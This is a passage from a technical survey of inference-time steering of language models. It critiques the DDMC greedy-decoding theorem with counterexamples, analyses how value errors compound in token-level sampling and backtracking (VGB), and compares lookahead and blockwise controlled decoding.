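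Let o be the best response and g the greedy one. If one is shorter, the proof pads it with extra end-of-sequence tokens, which don't change its utility. Write R_k for the utility of the first k tokens of o minus that of the first k tokens of g. The main step uses a hybrid text made of the first k − 1 tokens of g followed by the k-th token of o:

- The hybrid and the first k tokens of o end in the same token, so by DDMC their utilities differ by at most |R_{k−1}|.
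- Greedy choice could have written the hybrid, so the text it wrote instead is worth at least as much.

Together these give R_k ≤ |R_{k−1}|. The proof applies this inequality repeatedly, back to the first token where the two responses differ, to bound the final shortfall by ε.

### Where the argument fails

The inequality limits R_k only from above. If the greedy text is far ahead at some point, R_k is a large negative number, and its absolute value then limits the next shortfall. The proof for EOFUL, which this one follows, assumes that no R_k is negative and never covers the other case. At the first difference, however, the greedy text is always level or ahead, because it has the better token after the same prefix. If no R_k is negative, the greedy text must be level there and at every later step, so it is exactly optimal whatever the value of ε.

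The counterexamples that follow are not in the paper, but they can be checked by hand. The first uses three-letter responses and ignores end-of-sequence tokens:

| Text so far | Utility | After adding A | After adding B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1.1 | 10.1 |
| B | 1.1 | 1 | 10 |
| AA | 1.1 | 10.1 | 18.9 |
| BA | 1 | 10 | 18.8 |
| AB | 10.1 | 10.1 | 10.1 |
| BB | 10 | 10 | 10 |

Adding the same letter to the end of two texts of equal length never moves them further apart. For instance, AA and BB differ by 8.9, and so do AAB and BBB. Greedy choice picks B, then BB, and ends with a response worth 10, while the best response, AAB, is worth 18.9. The two responses differ by 0.1 after the first letter, so the theorem would limit the loss to 0.1, but the loss is 8.9.

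The utility in this table drops only once, from 1.1 for B to 1 for BA. Adding 0.1 to the value of every two- and three-letter text removes this drop and leaves all the gaps between equally long texts unchanged, so the theorem still fails when the utility is monotone.

The assumption about ε could instead be read more strictly, so that replacing any one token of the best text o, at the point where it is added, changes the utility by at most ε. This excludes the example, since the utilities of AA and AB differ by 9, but it also makes every response nearly optimal, greedy or not. For any response y of length L, replacing o's new token with y's at each position changes the utility by at most ε. By DDMC, replacing the earlier tokens as well adds at most the gap that already existed. The gap therefore grows by at most ε per token, and the utility of y is within Lε of the optimum.

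The regret bounds require ε to be at most of order 1/√T. On the stricter reading, a decision maker who picked tokens at random would then lose at most order L/√T per round, or L√T in total. That total is no worse than the bounds for the two algorithms, so the bounds would hold without any learning.

Even on the stricter reading, greedy choice can lose far more than ε. Consider responses of 30 letters, each A or B. The utility of an unfinished text is 0.01 times the number of Bs in it. The utility of a finished response is 1 minus 0.01 times the number of Bs among its first 29 letters. Adding the same letter to two texts leaves the distance between them unchanged, so DDMC holds. The utility never falls as a text grows, and replacing one letter never changes it by more than 0.01. Greedy choice writes 29 Bs and ends with a utility of 0.71, the lowest of any finished response, although by the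 theorem it should get at least 0.99.

Greedy choice fails here because DDMC limits the distances between texts but not their order. The text with more Bs is ahead until the last letter and behind after it, by the same amount. Greedy choice would work if adding the same token to two equally long texts never reversed their order. The greedy text would then be the best text of its length at every step, so greedy choice would be exactly optimal for responses of a fixed length, without DDMC or ε. This condition is also demanding, because the next word can easily reverse a slight lead, as the sentences with "always" and "never" show.

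### When the utility is the model's own probability

Shin and colleagues apply the theorem to ordinary decoding, where the utility of a text is the probability the language model gives it. They write that if this probability satisfies DDMC, greedy decoding finds the most likely response exactly, and they offer this as an explanation for why greedy decoding works so well.

DDMC is very implausible for this utility. Suppose two prefixes y and z of equal length have the same probability p. Appending a token τ gives them probabilities p · π_ref(τ | y) and p · π_ref(τ | z), which DDMC requires to be equal. Every token must therefore be as likely after y as after z. For prefixes of a given length, the model's next-token distribution would have to depend only on the prefix's probability, not its content. Using log-probabilities leads to the same conclusion.

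Nor does DDMC make greedy decoding exact. In the following two-token example, again not from the paper, each entry in the last three columns is the probability of the whole response:

| First token | Probability | Then A | Then B | Then C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.35 |
| B | 0.50 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.25 |
| C | 0.10 | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.05 |

DDMC holds for every pair of first tokens. Greedy decoding writes BC, with probability 0.25, while AC has probability 0.35.

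*Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models* (Pachet and Roy, 2026) proves that finding the most likely response is NP-hard. The proof relies on equally likely prefixes continuing differently, which DDMC forbids. It starts from a logical formula with m yes-or-no variables. The model first generates m random bits that assign values to the variables, with all assignments equally likely. If the assignment satisfies the formula, the model stops. Otherwise it generates one of two extra tokens, each with probability one half, and then stops. A response with a satisfying assignment is therefore twice as likely as one without, so finding the most likely response reveals whether the formula can be satisfied.

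*On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors* (Stahlberg and Byrne, 2019) used exact search to find a neural translation model's most likely German translation of each of 2,169 English sentences. The search could discard any prefix already less likely than the best complete translation found so far, because adding words never makes a text more likely. Greedy decoding missed the most likely translation for 73.6% of the sentences. The most likely translation was empty for 51.8% of them.

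These misses improved the translations. Greedy translations scored 29.3 on BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation, while the most likely translations scored 2.1. Greedy decoding therefore worked well here because it failed to maximise probability, which is the opposite of the explanation the theorem was meant to provide.

Later models had the same problem, though less often after fine-tuning. In *MAP's not dead yet*, Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel (2023) used exact search to find the most likely response to each of 1,000 prompts for LLaMA-7B and two fine-tuned versions of it, Alpaca and Guanaco. That response was empty for 70.7% of prompts with the base model, 16% with Alpaca and 7.7% with Guanaco. They attribute this to open-ended questions having so many acceptable answers that each one gets a tiny probability. A blank reply is always identical, so it can be rare and still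 be more likely than any single answer. These models are old and small, and the rates may be much lower for current ones.

### The evidence for DDMC

Shin and colleagues tested DDMC on TruthfulQA, which contains questions that invite false answers, and on HH-RLHF, the collection of chatbot comparisons used to test ARGS. They joined each query to its answers and cut pairs of these texts to equal lengths. They then grouped the pairs by how many tokens the two texts shared at the end. To get an embedding of 4,096 numbers for each text, they averaged Llama3-8B-Instruct's last-layer activations over all the text's tokens.

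They measured the distance between two embeddings in two ways, as the Euclidean distance and as the difference between the sums of their 4,096 numbers. On both datasets, the average distance tended to fall as the number of shared final tokens rose. The fall was steepest over the first few shared tokens and more pronounced on HH-RLHF. The same tendency appeared on two further datasets and with several other distance measures.

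This is much weaker than DDMC, as Shin and colleagues partly acknowledge when they describe the condition as verified "in an average sense". DDMC has to hold for every pair of texts and every token, but an average distance can fall even if many of the individual distances grow. The distances also don't measure utility, because nobody rated the texts and summing the coordinates of an embedding amounts to choosing θ arbitrarily.

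Averaging over tokens probably produces some of the decline by itself. If two texts have ten different tokens followed by ten identical ones, and the identical tokens have identical activations, the distance between the averages is half what it was after the first ten. In a real model the activations also depend on the earlier text, so the effect is only partial, but it would appear even if the shared tokens determined which answer was right. The grouping may add to the decline. In Shin and colleagues' illustration, one of the pairs with a shared ending is two identical one-token texts, whose distance is zero. If the experiments included such pairs, they would lower the averages for shared endings.

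A more direct test would score pairs of prefixes with the actual utility, add the same token to both, and count how often the gap between their scores widens. It should also count how often their order reverses, because these reversals cause greedy choice to fail.

The EOFUL simulation provides some unintended evidence. It used an artificial utility with a known θ, so Shin and colleagues could compare EOFUL with greedy choice based on the true utility. In one of the last rounds, greedy choice scored 22.87 and EOFUL scored 28.34. In another, greedy choice scored −2.99, while a garbled reply from a method that used θ with the wrong sign scored 56.36. These are single examples, but in the second, greedy choice was clearly far from optimal. Shin and colleagues also remark that greedy decoding is not always optimal.

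The assumption of a small ε is doubtful too. *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (2024) proposes that replacing a single token with another likely one can change the outcome of the whole text. In its example, a model asked to name the British head of state first writes the current year, and writing 2021 or 2024 leads to different answers. If the utility of a prefix reflects how the answer will turn out, one such token can lose most of the reward. However, the paper also proposes that most tokens affect only the wording.

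### Adding several tokens at once

An appendix relaxes DDMC so that it applies only to blocks of k tokens. If the same k tokens follow two equally long texts, the gap must be no wider at the end of the block than at the start, but it may widen in between. DDMC implies this condition for every k. The corresponding algorithms use a form of lookahead, trying every possible block of k tokens and adding the best one.

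With a one-word block, "It is always" and "It is never" violate the condition as soon as "safe" follows. In a longer block, later words may close the gap, but they are not guaranteed to. The number of evaluations grows quickly with block length, because n tokens make n^k possible blocks of k tokens. With the 15 candidates per step that Shin and colleagues allow in their simulation, blocks of three require 3,375 evaluations. With a vocabulary of 150,000, even blocks of two require 22.5 billion.

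Shin and colleagues only outline the proof for blocks. The outline uses the same one-sided inequality to relate the gap after each block to the gap before it, so it has the same flaw. In the 30-letter example, choosing the best block of three letters at a time still produces 27 Bs before reaching the final block. The score rises from 0.71 to 0.73, while the best response scores 1.

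## How small value errors grow over a long response

Sampling with the exact soft value reproduces the target distribution π*. In practice, a trained network only approximates this value, and steering uses the approximation at every token.

Rohatgi and colleagues measure the error on the scale of W(prefix) = exp(V/β), which is the average of exp(r/β) over the base model's continuations. The sampling rule uses W directly, drawing token z with probability proportional to π_ref(z | prefix) · W(prefix, z). The same rule works when the target is the base model restricted to responses that pass a test. In that case, W(prefix) is the probability that the base model completes the prefix into a response that passes.

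A learned version Ŵ has relative error ε if it always lies between W/(1 + ε) and (1 + ε)W. The error in the soft value V is then at most β log(1 + ε), so stronger steering (a smaller β) requires a more accurate V to reach the same ε.

### A slight preference for one letter

In the earlier example, the base model picks each letter uniformly from a, b and c, and the target is its responses without a c. Exact steering picks a and b equally often. If Ŵ is too high by a factor of 1 + ε whenever the latest letter is a, and otherwise correct, steering picks a with probability (1 + ε)/(2 + ε), which is 52.4% for ε = 0.1.

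KL divergence adds up over tokens, and each token here contributes about ε²/8, so the total over H tokens is about Hε²/8. Pinsker's inequality bounds the total variation distance by the square root of half the KL divergence, which is about ε√H/4. Rohatgi and colleagues prove a lower bound of the same order by counting the a's. The expected surplus of a's grows in proportion to H, while random variation in the count grows only in proportion to √H, so the surplus eventually exceeds the variation.

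| Length | Expected surplus of a's | KL divergence from target | Total variation distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.001 | 0.02 |
| 100 | 2.4 | 0.11 | 0.19 |
| 1,000 | 24 | 1.1 | 0.55 |
| 10,000 | 238 | 11 | 0.98 |

This example is close to the worst case for small errors. If the relative error is at most ε everywhere, the argument behind Hoeffding's lemma limits the divergence at each token to log²(1 + ε)/2, or about ε²/2. The total variation distance is therefore at most about ε√H/2 for any reward and base model, and the regret is at most about βHε²/2.

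Rohatgi and colleagues state that, in a KL-regularised version of the example, regret can grow in proportion to the value error rather than its square. The calculation behind this is wrong because it keeps one positive term of the divergence and leaves out the negative ones. For a value error of β/10 at a step where all three letters are equally good, their inequality gives a divergence of at least 0.022, but the actual value is 0.0011. The regret does grow in proportion to the response's length.

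These errors don't lower the reward in the three-letter example, because Ŵ is still zero after any c and every response passes. But they distort the mixture of responses. With ε = 1, a 100-letter response with equal numbers of a's and b's becomes about 360 times less likely than it should be.

### A value that is one token late

An error in the value estimate can also remove the guidance completely. Suppose the base model writes H uniformly random bits, the reward is the fraction of 1s, and β = 1/H. Under the target distribution, each bit is then 1 with probability 0.73. Suppose also that the estimate Ŵ for each prefix equals the correct value of that prefix without its latest bit. Ŵ is then the same whether the next bit is 0 or 1, so steering has no effect and each bit is still 1 with probability 0.5, as in the base model.

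The average reward stays at 0.5 instead of 0.73, and the regret is 0.12 at every length. Yet the relative error never exceeds a factor of two, and the error in the soft value is at most 0.62/H. For 100 bits, that is 0.0062 on a reward that runs from 0 to 1. The effect of this error depends on its size relative to β, which is only 0.01 here.

Delays like this can arise in training. Rohatgi and colleagues built a task in which each block of four or five bits ends with a bit that records whether the earlier ones contain an odd number of 1s. The response passes only if every such bit is 0. The last free bit in a block determines whether the final bit will be 0, but to judge that choice the network has to compute a parity, which is hard to learn by gradient descent. One bit later, it only has to read the final bit. In the middle of training, the networks had learned to judge the final bits but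 not the choices that determine them. Token-by-token steering then has to guess the last free bit in each block, so with ten blocks it passes about once in a thousand attempts.

### Errors that do not grow

Some inaccurate values do no more harm in a long response than in a short one. Rohatgi and colleagues call Ŵ consistent if, at every prefix, it equals the base model's average of Ŵ one token later. A consistent Ŵ satisfies the recursion that defines the soft value, so it is the exact value for a slightly different reward. As with the exact soft value, the intermediate values cancel, and only the errors at the finished responses remain.

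The single-token calculation then applies once to the whole response. With ε = 0.1, the total variation distance from π* is at most 0.05, however long the response is.

The biased value in the three-letter example fails this test. At a prefix ending in b, its average over the next letter is 1 + ε/2 times its own value at that prefix. Normalising at each step makes the probabilities sum to one but doesn't remove the mismatch, so the steered model weights each response by (1 + ε) to the power of its number of a's.

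A network trained to predict rewards won't necessarily give consistent values. One way to guarantee consistency is to train a second language model and define Ŵ through the ratio of its token probabilities to the base model's. Rohatgi and colleagues suggest that this consistency explains why such implicit values had seemed to work better for token-level steering. But implicit values may be harder to learn, and a consistent Ŵ can still be the exact value for an entirely wrong reward.

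### Steering that can delete tokens

In the delayed example, the information about each bit arrives only after the sampler has fixed that bit. Rohatgi and colleagues therefore let the sampler undo earlier choices. Their algorithm, VGB (value-guided sampling with stochastic backtracking), generalises a random walk that Sinclair and Jerrum introduced in 1989 to turn approximate counts of solutions into nearly uniform samples.

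The walk moves among prefixes, starting from the empty response. At each step it does the following:

1. With probability one half, it stays where it is. This is a technical device that makes the walk settle down.
2. Otherwise, it gives each possible next token z the weight π_ref(z | prefix) · Ŵ(prefix, z), as in ordinary steering.
3. It gives deletion of the latest token the weight Ŵ(prefix).
4. It picks one of these moves with probability proportional to its weight. A finished response allows only deletion.

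With the delayed value, the late information now affects how often a move is a deletion. This happens 41% of the time from a prefix ending in 1 and 65% of the time from a prefix ending in 0.

Multiplying all the weights at a prefix by the base model's probability of writing that prefix doesn't change the odds between the moves. After this rescaling, adding z and deleting it again both have weight π_ref(prefix, z) · Ŵ(prefix, z), so each link between neighbouring prefixes has the same weight in both directions. In the long run, such a walk spends time at each prefix in proportion to the total weight of its links, because it then crosses each link equally often each way.

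A finished response y has only one link. If the sampler uses the true reward for y, the link's weight is π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β), which is π*(y) up to a constant. In the long run, the walk therefore visits finished responses in exactly the proportions given by π*, and errors in the intermediate values affect only how long the walk takes.

The walk is slow even with perfect values. The weights for all possible additions then sum to the weight for deletion, so the walk adds and deletes tokens equally often. Not counting steps where it stays put, it takes H² moves on average to first reach the end of a response of H tokens. For a 1,000-token response, that is a million moves, compared with 1,000 for ordinary steering.

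### What the guarantees assume

The main theorem assumes that the relative error is at most ε at every prefix and that the true reward is available for finished responses. After roughly H² · (1 + ε)⁴ · log(1/δ) steps, ignoring logarithmic factors, the distribution of finished responses is within total variation distance δ of π*. The walk stops at a finished response with probability at least 1/(8(1 + ε)H), and must be restarted if it stops at an unfinished prefix. With restarts, the total is about H³ steps, which a known modification reduces to H². Values that are off by a factor of two can require up to 16 times as many steps as exact values, but the final accuracy is the same.

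Training usually can't guarantee a bound at every prefix. A second theorem requires only that Ŵ/W and W/Ŵ each average at most 1 + ε over prefixes drawn from π*, and it doesn't need the true reward, but its guarantee is weaker. VGB gives all but a fraction δ of the target's responses at least δ/(48H(1 + ε)²) of their proper probability. With 100 tokens, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.1, one of these responses could still be 58,000 times too rare. This shortfall grows linearly with length rather than exponentially, so for a pass-or-fail reward, best-of-N over enough VGB samples can nearly match the target's pass rate. The number of steps grows with H⁵, so the theorem only shows what is possible in principle.

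### Brackets, test cases and a missing letter

In the experiments, Rohatgi and colleagues stopped each walk at its first finished response. This saves time, but the theorems no longer apply to the result.

The main test used the Dyck grammar, the set of correctly nested strings of round and square brackets. A small transformer trained on strings of 32 brackets, 80% of them square, had to continue an unusual opening made only of round brackets. The value network learned from 10,000 of the model's own attempts. The table covers 3,000 completions per method, each 17 tokens long and generated without access to the true reward.

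| Method | Average steps | Correct | Distinct correct completions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 17 | 2.8% | 43 |
| Token-by-token sampling | 17 | 58.0% | 132 |
| Draw 8 tokens at each step, keep the best | 136 | 97.5% | 18 |
| VGB | 393 | 93.2% | 137 |
| VGB with momentum | 78 | 96.4% | 120 |

VGB was much more accurate than token-by-token sampling without losing variety, whereas keeping the best of eight tokens produced only 18 different correct answers. Adding momentum, which makes VGB's walk less likely to reverse direction, cut the computation fivefold. Backtracking could also help well before the end of a response. On one prompt, the first mistake most often came at token 4, 5, 6 or 8, and the estimated values dropped soon afterwards.

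If a program can check the finished answer, though, restarting token-by-token sampling until it passes would take about 29 steps. The reason to use VGB would then be to get the right mixture of responses. Rohatgi and colleagues tested this on 12 prompts, using the true reward at the end and comparing the positions of the opening brackets. The average error was 0.25 for VGB and 0.39 for token-by-token sampling, and VGB did better on every prompt. VGB with momentum did not have this advantage. Rejection sampling of whole responses has no error and needed 604 steps on average, compared with 416 for VGB, so at this length VGB saved less than a third of the steps.

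In a second task, Qwen2.5-0.5B wrote test cases for a Python function that appends an item to a list. VGB matched the correct distribution of test-case lengths better than token-by-token sampling did, with an error of 70 compared with 92, a gap of about two standard errors. The two methods hardly differed in the mix of data types or the share of distinct test cases. VGB was also more accurate when the value network used internal activations averaged over all the tokens so far, but not when it used only the latest token's activations.

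The third task was to write a one-sentence, 32-token story without the letter "e". The base model managed this in 6 of 10,000 attempts. The usual method, locally constrained decoding, forbids any token containing an "e". It can reach a point where no allowed token continues the text well, as in one story that contains the misspelling "hamburgars".

Rohatgi and colleagues used VGB here without a trained value, setting Ŵ to α^(tokens remaining) for text without an "e" and to zero otherwise. α cancels in ordinary steering, but in VGB it affects how often the walk deletes a token. With α = 0.5, the walk deletes a token 36% of the time when the base model's next token has a 0.9 probability of containing no "e", and 83% of the time when that probability is 0.1. Across values of α from 0.1 to 0.5, GPT-4o-mini rated VGB's sentences as more coherent than those of locally constrained decoding, and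 a larger Qwen model assigned them higher probability.

### What a verifier of prefixes saves

Rohatgi and colleagues took the bracket and test-case tasks from *On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation* (Botta, Li and colleagues, 2025), which used a simpler form of backtracking. The goal in that paper is to find any response that satisfies a constraint and that the base model could have written, using as few calls to the base model as possible. A process verifier checks whether some continuation of a prefix satisfies the constraint, so for a pass-or-fail reward it gives the highest reward achievable from that prefix.

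Botta and colleagues show that a perfect verifier gives the same exponential saving as exact values did in the earlier case of 30 two-way choices. They also prove that, without a verifier, finding an acceptable response can be NP-hard even if the base model writes random bits and checking a finished response is easy. Their proof encodes the knapsack problem, in which the task is to choose weights from a given set that add up to an exact total.

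Another of the paper's lower bounds uses a task where the response must contain an even number of 1s. The base model always outputs a last bit that makes the number odd, except after one hidden string of D − 1 bits, and finding that string takes on the order of 2^(D−1) calls. A process verifier, as the paper defines it, wouldn't help, because any unfinished string can be extended to one with an even number of 1s. The difficulty comes from the base model's probabilities, which a soft value would take into account but this kind of verifier does not.

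The practical method samples tokens until a trained verifier objects. It then erases the last B tokens, rewrites those positions greedily and carries on, up to a fixed number of times. To see how far back to go, Botta and colleagues took bracket strings that had led their model into an error at the very next token, erased the end once and let the model continue:

| Tokens erased | Completion accuracy |
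|---|---|
| 0 | 0.331 |
| 1 | 0.366 |
| 2 | 0.438 |
| 4 | 0.591 |
| 8 | 0.790 |

Erasing one token barely helps, which suggests that the problem starts well before the visible mistake. But the original prompts were 25 to 31 tokens long, and a full string has 32, so erasing eight tokens seems to have removed part of the prompt, along with some of the unusual brackets that led to the model's errors. Part of the gain from erasing eight tokens may therefore come from making the task easier.

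A trained verifier with a single linear layer reached 0.921 on the same strings when it could erase six tokens up to four times. On 10,000 new prompts, erasing four tokens up to four times reduced errors from 462 to 200 under plain sampling, and from 240 to 179 when the sampler already excluded the least likely tokens.

The evidence from a full-sized language model is weaker. CodeLlama, with 7 billion parameters, had to write 800 test cases, and the share that were both correct and distinct rose from 0.660 to 0.714. The standard error of the first figure is 0.042, so the difference could be due to chance. With a verifier that gave random scores, the share was 0.663.

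### Error bounds for two newer samplers

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ETS*, avoid training a value at all. At each of I points in the response, their method draws M candidate continuations from the base model. It estimates W for each by completing it several times and averaging exp(r/β), then picks a candidate with probability proportional to its estimate. If every estimate is within ε of W in absolute terms, the total variation distance from π* is at most of order

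I/√M + I · ε

Doubling the number of guidance points therefore requires four times as many candidates to keep the first term the same. This formula omits constants that grow roughly with exp(1/β)/Z for rewards of moderate size and can be very large when good responses are rare.

The bound is smallest for I = 1, where the method chooses once among complete responses. Li and colleagues caution that this doesn't make I = 1 the best choice, because they assume the same ε at every point. In practice, the estimates may be more accurate at some points in the response than at others.

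This bound grows with the number of steps, not with its square root, because an absolute error can give a hopeless token a positive value. A small relative error can't do this, since Ŵ must be zero wherever W is. If each step has a 1% chance of adding a token that ruins the response, about 63% of 100-token responses are ruined.

Madhow, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Learnable Chernoff Baselines for Provable Inference-Time Alignment*, separate the error in the value from the error in sampling with it. For the value, they measure the root-mean-square error of V/β on the base model's own text. If it is ε at each of H steps, their bound on the total variation distance is about

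(exp(2B)/2) · ε · √H

where B is the largest absolute reward divided by β. The square root is back, at the price of a factor that depends on how strongly one steers. For rewards between −0.5 and 0.5, the factor is 1.4 at β = 1 and about 11,000 at β = 0.1.

Exact rejection sampling accepts each proposed token with probability exp(V/β) divided by a ceiling that no value can exceed, so it rejects nearly every proposal when typical values lie far below the ceiling. To avoid this, Madhow and colleagues train a lower ceiling for each prefix, which the next value should exceed with probability at most δ, and they treat any value above that ceiling as equal to it. This approximation causes the sampling error, which is at most a sum over steps of terms proportional to δ.

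They tested this on LLaDA-8B, a language model that fills in masked tokens instead of writing from left to right. The task was to write a story whose three sentences began with A, B and C.

| Method | Average reward | Computation relative to one response |
|---|---|---|
| Unguided | 0.766 | 1.0 |
| Best-of-2 | 0.893 | 2.0 |
| Exact rejection at each step | 0.923 | 12.6 |
| Learned ceilings | 0.917 | 1.6 |

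The saving is large, but these runs used δ = 0.5, which makes each term of the bound at least 1. Total variation distance never exceeds 1, so the theorem guarantees nothing about these runs. Learned ceilings also can't correct a flawed value. In a simpler test with two clusters of points, they matched exact rejection with 8% of the proposals, but both methods missed the target in the same way because they used the same flawed value.

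The bounds for the different methods compare as follows:

| Method | Error measured by | Limit on total variation distance |
|---|---|---|
| Token-by-token sampling | Largest relative error in W | Order ε√H |
| The same, with a consistent value | Largest relative error in W | Order ε |
| VGB with the true reward at the end | Largest relative error in W | As small as desired, for H² to H³ steps |
| ETS | Largest absolute error in W | Order I/√M + Iε |
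| Exact rejection at each step (Madhow and colleagues) | Average error of V/β on base-model text | Order exp(2B) · ε√H |

### Training the value where steering leads

The factor exp(2B) reflects the difference between the text used to train the value and the text that steering produces. In the example with the fraction of 1s, a typical steered response of 100 bits has 73 ones. The base model writes at least that many in about one of every 400,000 responses. A network trained on 10,000 base-model responses would have to extrapolate over most of the region where steering uses it.

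Rohatgi and colleagues prove that a value estimate can be highly accurate on the base model's text and still be useless for steering. In a 30-bit version of their construction, one secret response that begins with fifteen 0s gets a large weight, the other responses that begin that way get a tiny weight, and all remaining responses get zero. The estimated value is exact for the first 15 tokens but doesn't account for the secret response after that. Its average relative error on base-model text is 0.00003, because the base model rarely begins a response with fifteen 0s. But the target puts half its probability on the secret response, and the estimates give no information about which response that is.

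The usual training loss, squared error, adds to the problem because it limits the absolute error in W, which is a weak requirement when W is tiny. In the example of 30 two-way choices, a network that outputs zero throughout the first half of the response is never off by more than 0.00003 there, yet it gives no guidance. Rohatgi and colleagues show that if the absolute error is at most ε times the base model's overall pass rate, adding that bound to every estimate meets the condition of their second theorem, with 2ε in place of ε. This correction requires a rough idea of how hard the prompt is.

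A more direct remedy is to retrain on prefixes written by the steered model, as Zhou and colleagues do in Q♯. But each round can learn only from rewards that the base model still reaches. With ten of the 30 choices already right, the base model completes the other 20 correctly about once in a million attempts, so all 10,000 continuations in a further round would almost certainly fail.

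## Looking further ahead, choosing in blocks, and steering only some tokens

Instead of retraining the value, a method can apply the same score further ahead. It tries every sequence of k tokens, scores the resulting prefixes, writes the first token of the best sequence, and searches again. In the earlier tree, where greedy choice by the mean value goes left and earns 0.1, a search with k = 2 finds the option worth 1 and goes right.

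### How much lookahead is enough

Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023), in *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, measured how much lookahead games require. Their dataset, BRIDGE, contains 155 deterministic environments: 67 based on Atari games, 55 levels from the Procgen games and 33 MiniGrid gridworlds. They computed exact values by enumerating every reachable state. They score an action by the average total reward if the player takes it and then acts at random until the end, which is the mean value with a random player as the base model.

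Always taking the highest-scoring action was optimal in 104 of the 155 environments. PPO found an optimal strategy within five million steps in 95 environments, and this greedy strategy was optimal in 80 of those. The greedy strategy was also optimal in 24 of the 60 environments where PPO failed.

The form of the rewards partly explains this success. Many of the environments give a single reward for reaching a goal and then end. In those environments, as with pass-or-fail text, greedy choice with exact values is bound to succeed.

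In the other 51 environments, the score needs correcting by value iteration. One round replaces each action's score with its immediate reward plus the highest score available at the next step. Running k − 1 rounds and then choosing greedily gives the same result as searching k steps ahead. Laidlaw and colleagues write that very small values of k are enough for nearly all the environments, but their own list includes at least two dozen that need a k of 6 or more. The number can rise steeply when the same game lasts longer:

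| Steps played | Pong | Breakout | Freeway |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 40 | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| 50 | 13 | 3 | 1 |
| 70 | 20 | 40 | 1 |
| 100 | 42 | 74 | 39 |
| 200 | – | 105 | 3 |

Pong has six actions, so looking 13 steps ahead means comparing 13 billion sequences.

These figures assume exact values. In practice, a player has to estimate them from random playouts, and a small difference between two actions takes many playouts to detect. The effective horizon combines both costs:

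H = the smallest value, over k, of k + log_A(m_k)

where A is the number of actions and m_k is the number of playouts per sequence needed for at least an even chance of finding an optimal strategy. In a game of T steps, the whole search then takes T² · A^H steps of play.

The case of 30 two-way choices shows why the formula adds the two terms. Exact mean values rank the options correctly, so k = 1 is enough in principle. But after a correct sequence of k choices, random play succeeds only once in 2^(30−k) attempts, and there are 2^k sequences to test. The product is about a billion for every k, so looking further ahead does not reduce the number of attempts needed. If each correct choice instead adds to the reward, the effective horizon is short, even if the whole reward arrives at the end.

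Randomness in the game doesn't seem to change this result much. Laidlaw, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments*, modified the BRIDGE games so that each step had a 25% chance of repeating the previous action. In more than half of them, choosing greedily by the random player's exact values still achieved at least 95% of the best possible return.

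### Why the game results transfer only partly to text

Text is deterministic in the same sense as these games, and the theory allows any starting strategy, not just the random player. The starting strategy can therefore be a language model, and greedy choice on its values is then greedy choice on the mean value from controlled decoding. But the counts from BRIDGE don't show how often this would be optimal for a reward on text.

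Language models also have far more options at each step. The BRIDGE games last 10 to 200 steps and have 3 to 18 actions, so each further step of lookahead multiplies the work by at most 18, compared with 150,000 for a language model with a vocabulary of that size. Keeping only the ten most probable tokens makes k = 3 feasible, at 1,000 sequences per step, but three tokens may not finish a phrase. In most of the Atari games, one action lasts half a second, so a few actions cover a meaningful stretch of play.

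However, the effective horizon can overstate the difficulty for a trained scorer. It implies that learning to play 30 steps of Pong takes about five billion steps of play, but PPO needed fewer than 500,000. Laidlaw and colleagues suggest that PPO reuses the skill of hitting the ball, whereas their theory treats every moment as a separate problem. A scorer for text can similarly apply what it learns from one prefix to another.

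Greedy choice may also do well where it isn't optimal. One method estimated the random player's values and chose greedily. Across seven full-length Atari games, it beat both PPO and DQN (another standard reinforcement learning method) in two games and one of them in three more.

### Choosing among sampled blocks

A decoder can look dozens of tokens ahead without listing every sequence by sampling from the base model. Mudgal and colleagues' blockwise controlled decoding draws K continuations of M tokens each, keeps the one whose prefix has the highest score, and repeats until the response ends.

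With a block length of M = 1, this method draws K candidate tokens and keeps the highest-scoring one, which is close to token-by-token steering. If M covers the whole response, the method is best-of-N with N = K. For values of M in between, the user sees text after every M tokens instead of waiting for K complete responses.

The divergence from the base model is at most the best-of-N bound for one block times the number of blocks. For responses of L tokens, this is

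KL ≤ ⌈L/M⌉ · [ log K − (K−1)/K ]

where the brackets around L/M mean rounding up. For K = 6, each block adds at most 0.96. Three blocks therefore add at most 2.9, about the same as the bound for choosing once among 50 whole responses.

Short blocks save the most computation if the score is accurate. In the case of 30 two-way choices, suppose a scorer can tell whether all the choices so far are right, and the method keeps drawing each block until it is:

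| Choices per block | Blocks | Average draws per block | Total choices generated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 2 | 60 |
| 5 | 6 | 32 | 960 |
| 10 | 3 | 1,024 | 30,720 |
| 30 | 1 | about 1 billion | about 32 billion |

Long blocks help when the score is late or noisy. In the earlier example where the value estimate ignored the latest bit, token-by-token steering had no effect. With blocks of ten bits, the same estimate ranks the blocks correctly by their first nine bits and ignores only the tenth. Longer blocks also require fewer decisions, so errors in the score have fewer chances to affect the response.

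### Controlled decoding's experiments with blocks

Mudgal and colleagues first reported their experiments in 2023, using PaLM 2-XXS, a small Google model. When the reward was reply length, blockwise selection with K = 6 matched best-of-50 in both length and KL divergence, but only with the scorer trained by CD-Q. The noisier CD-FUDGE scorer did much worse in blocks, although both scorers had worked well token by token.

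For helpfulness and harmlessness, token-by-token control had added little, but choosing in blocks improved results substantially with either scorer. Neither scorer matched best-of-N, which used the reward model itself. Blockwise selection also fell short of best-of-N on summaries, though it beat IPO, a method that fine-tunes the model on preferences.

Shorter blocks gave a worse trade-off between win rate and KL divergence on the helpfulness and harmlessness task. The experiment used blocks of at most 32 tokens, because longer ones would lose the efficiency advantage over best-of-N. Short blocks may look worse partly because Mudgal and colleagues calculated divergence with the upper bound above, which grows with the number of blocks. If the base model is nearly certain of the next token, all K draws are the same and choosing among them changes nothing, yet for K = 6 the bound still adds 0.96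 for that block. The draws often match for single tokens but rarely for blocks of 32, so the bound probably overstates the divergence most for short blocks.

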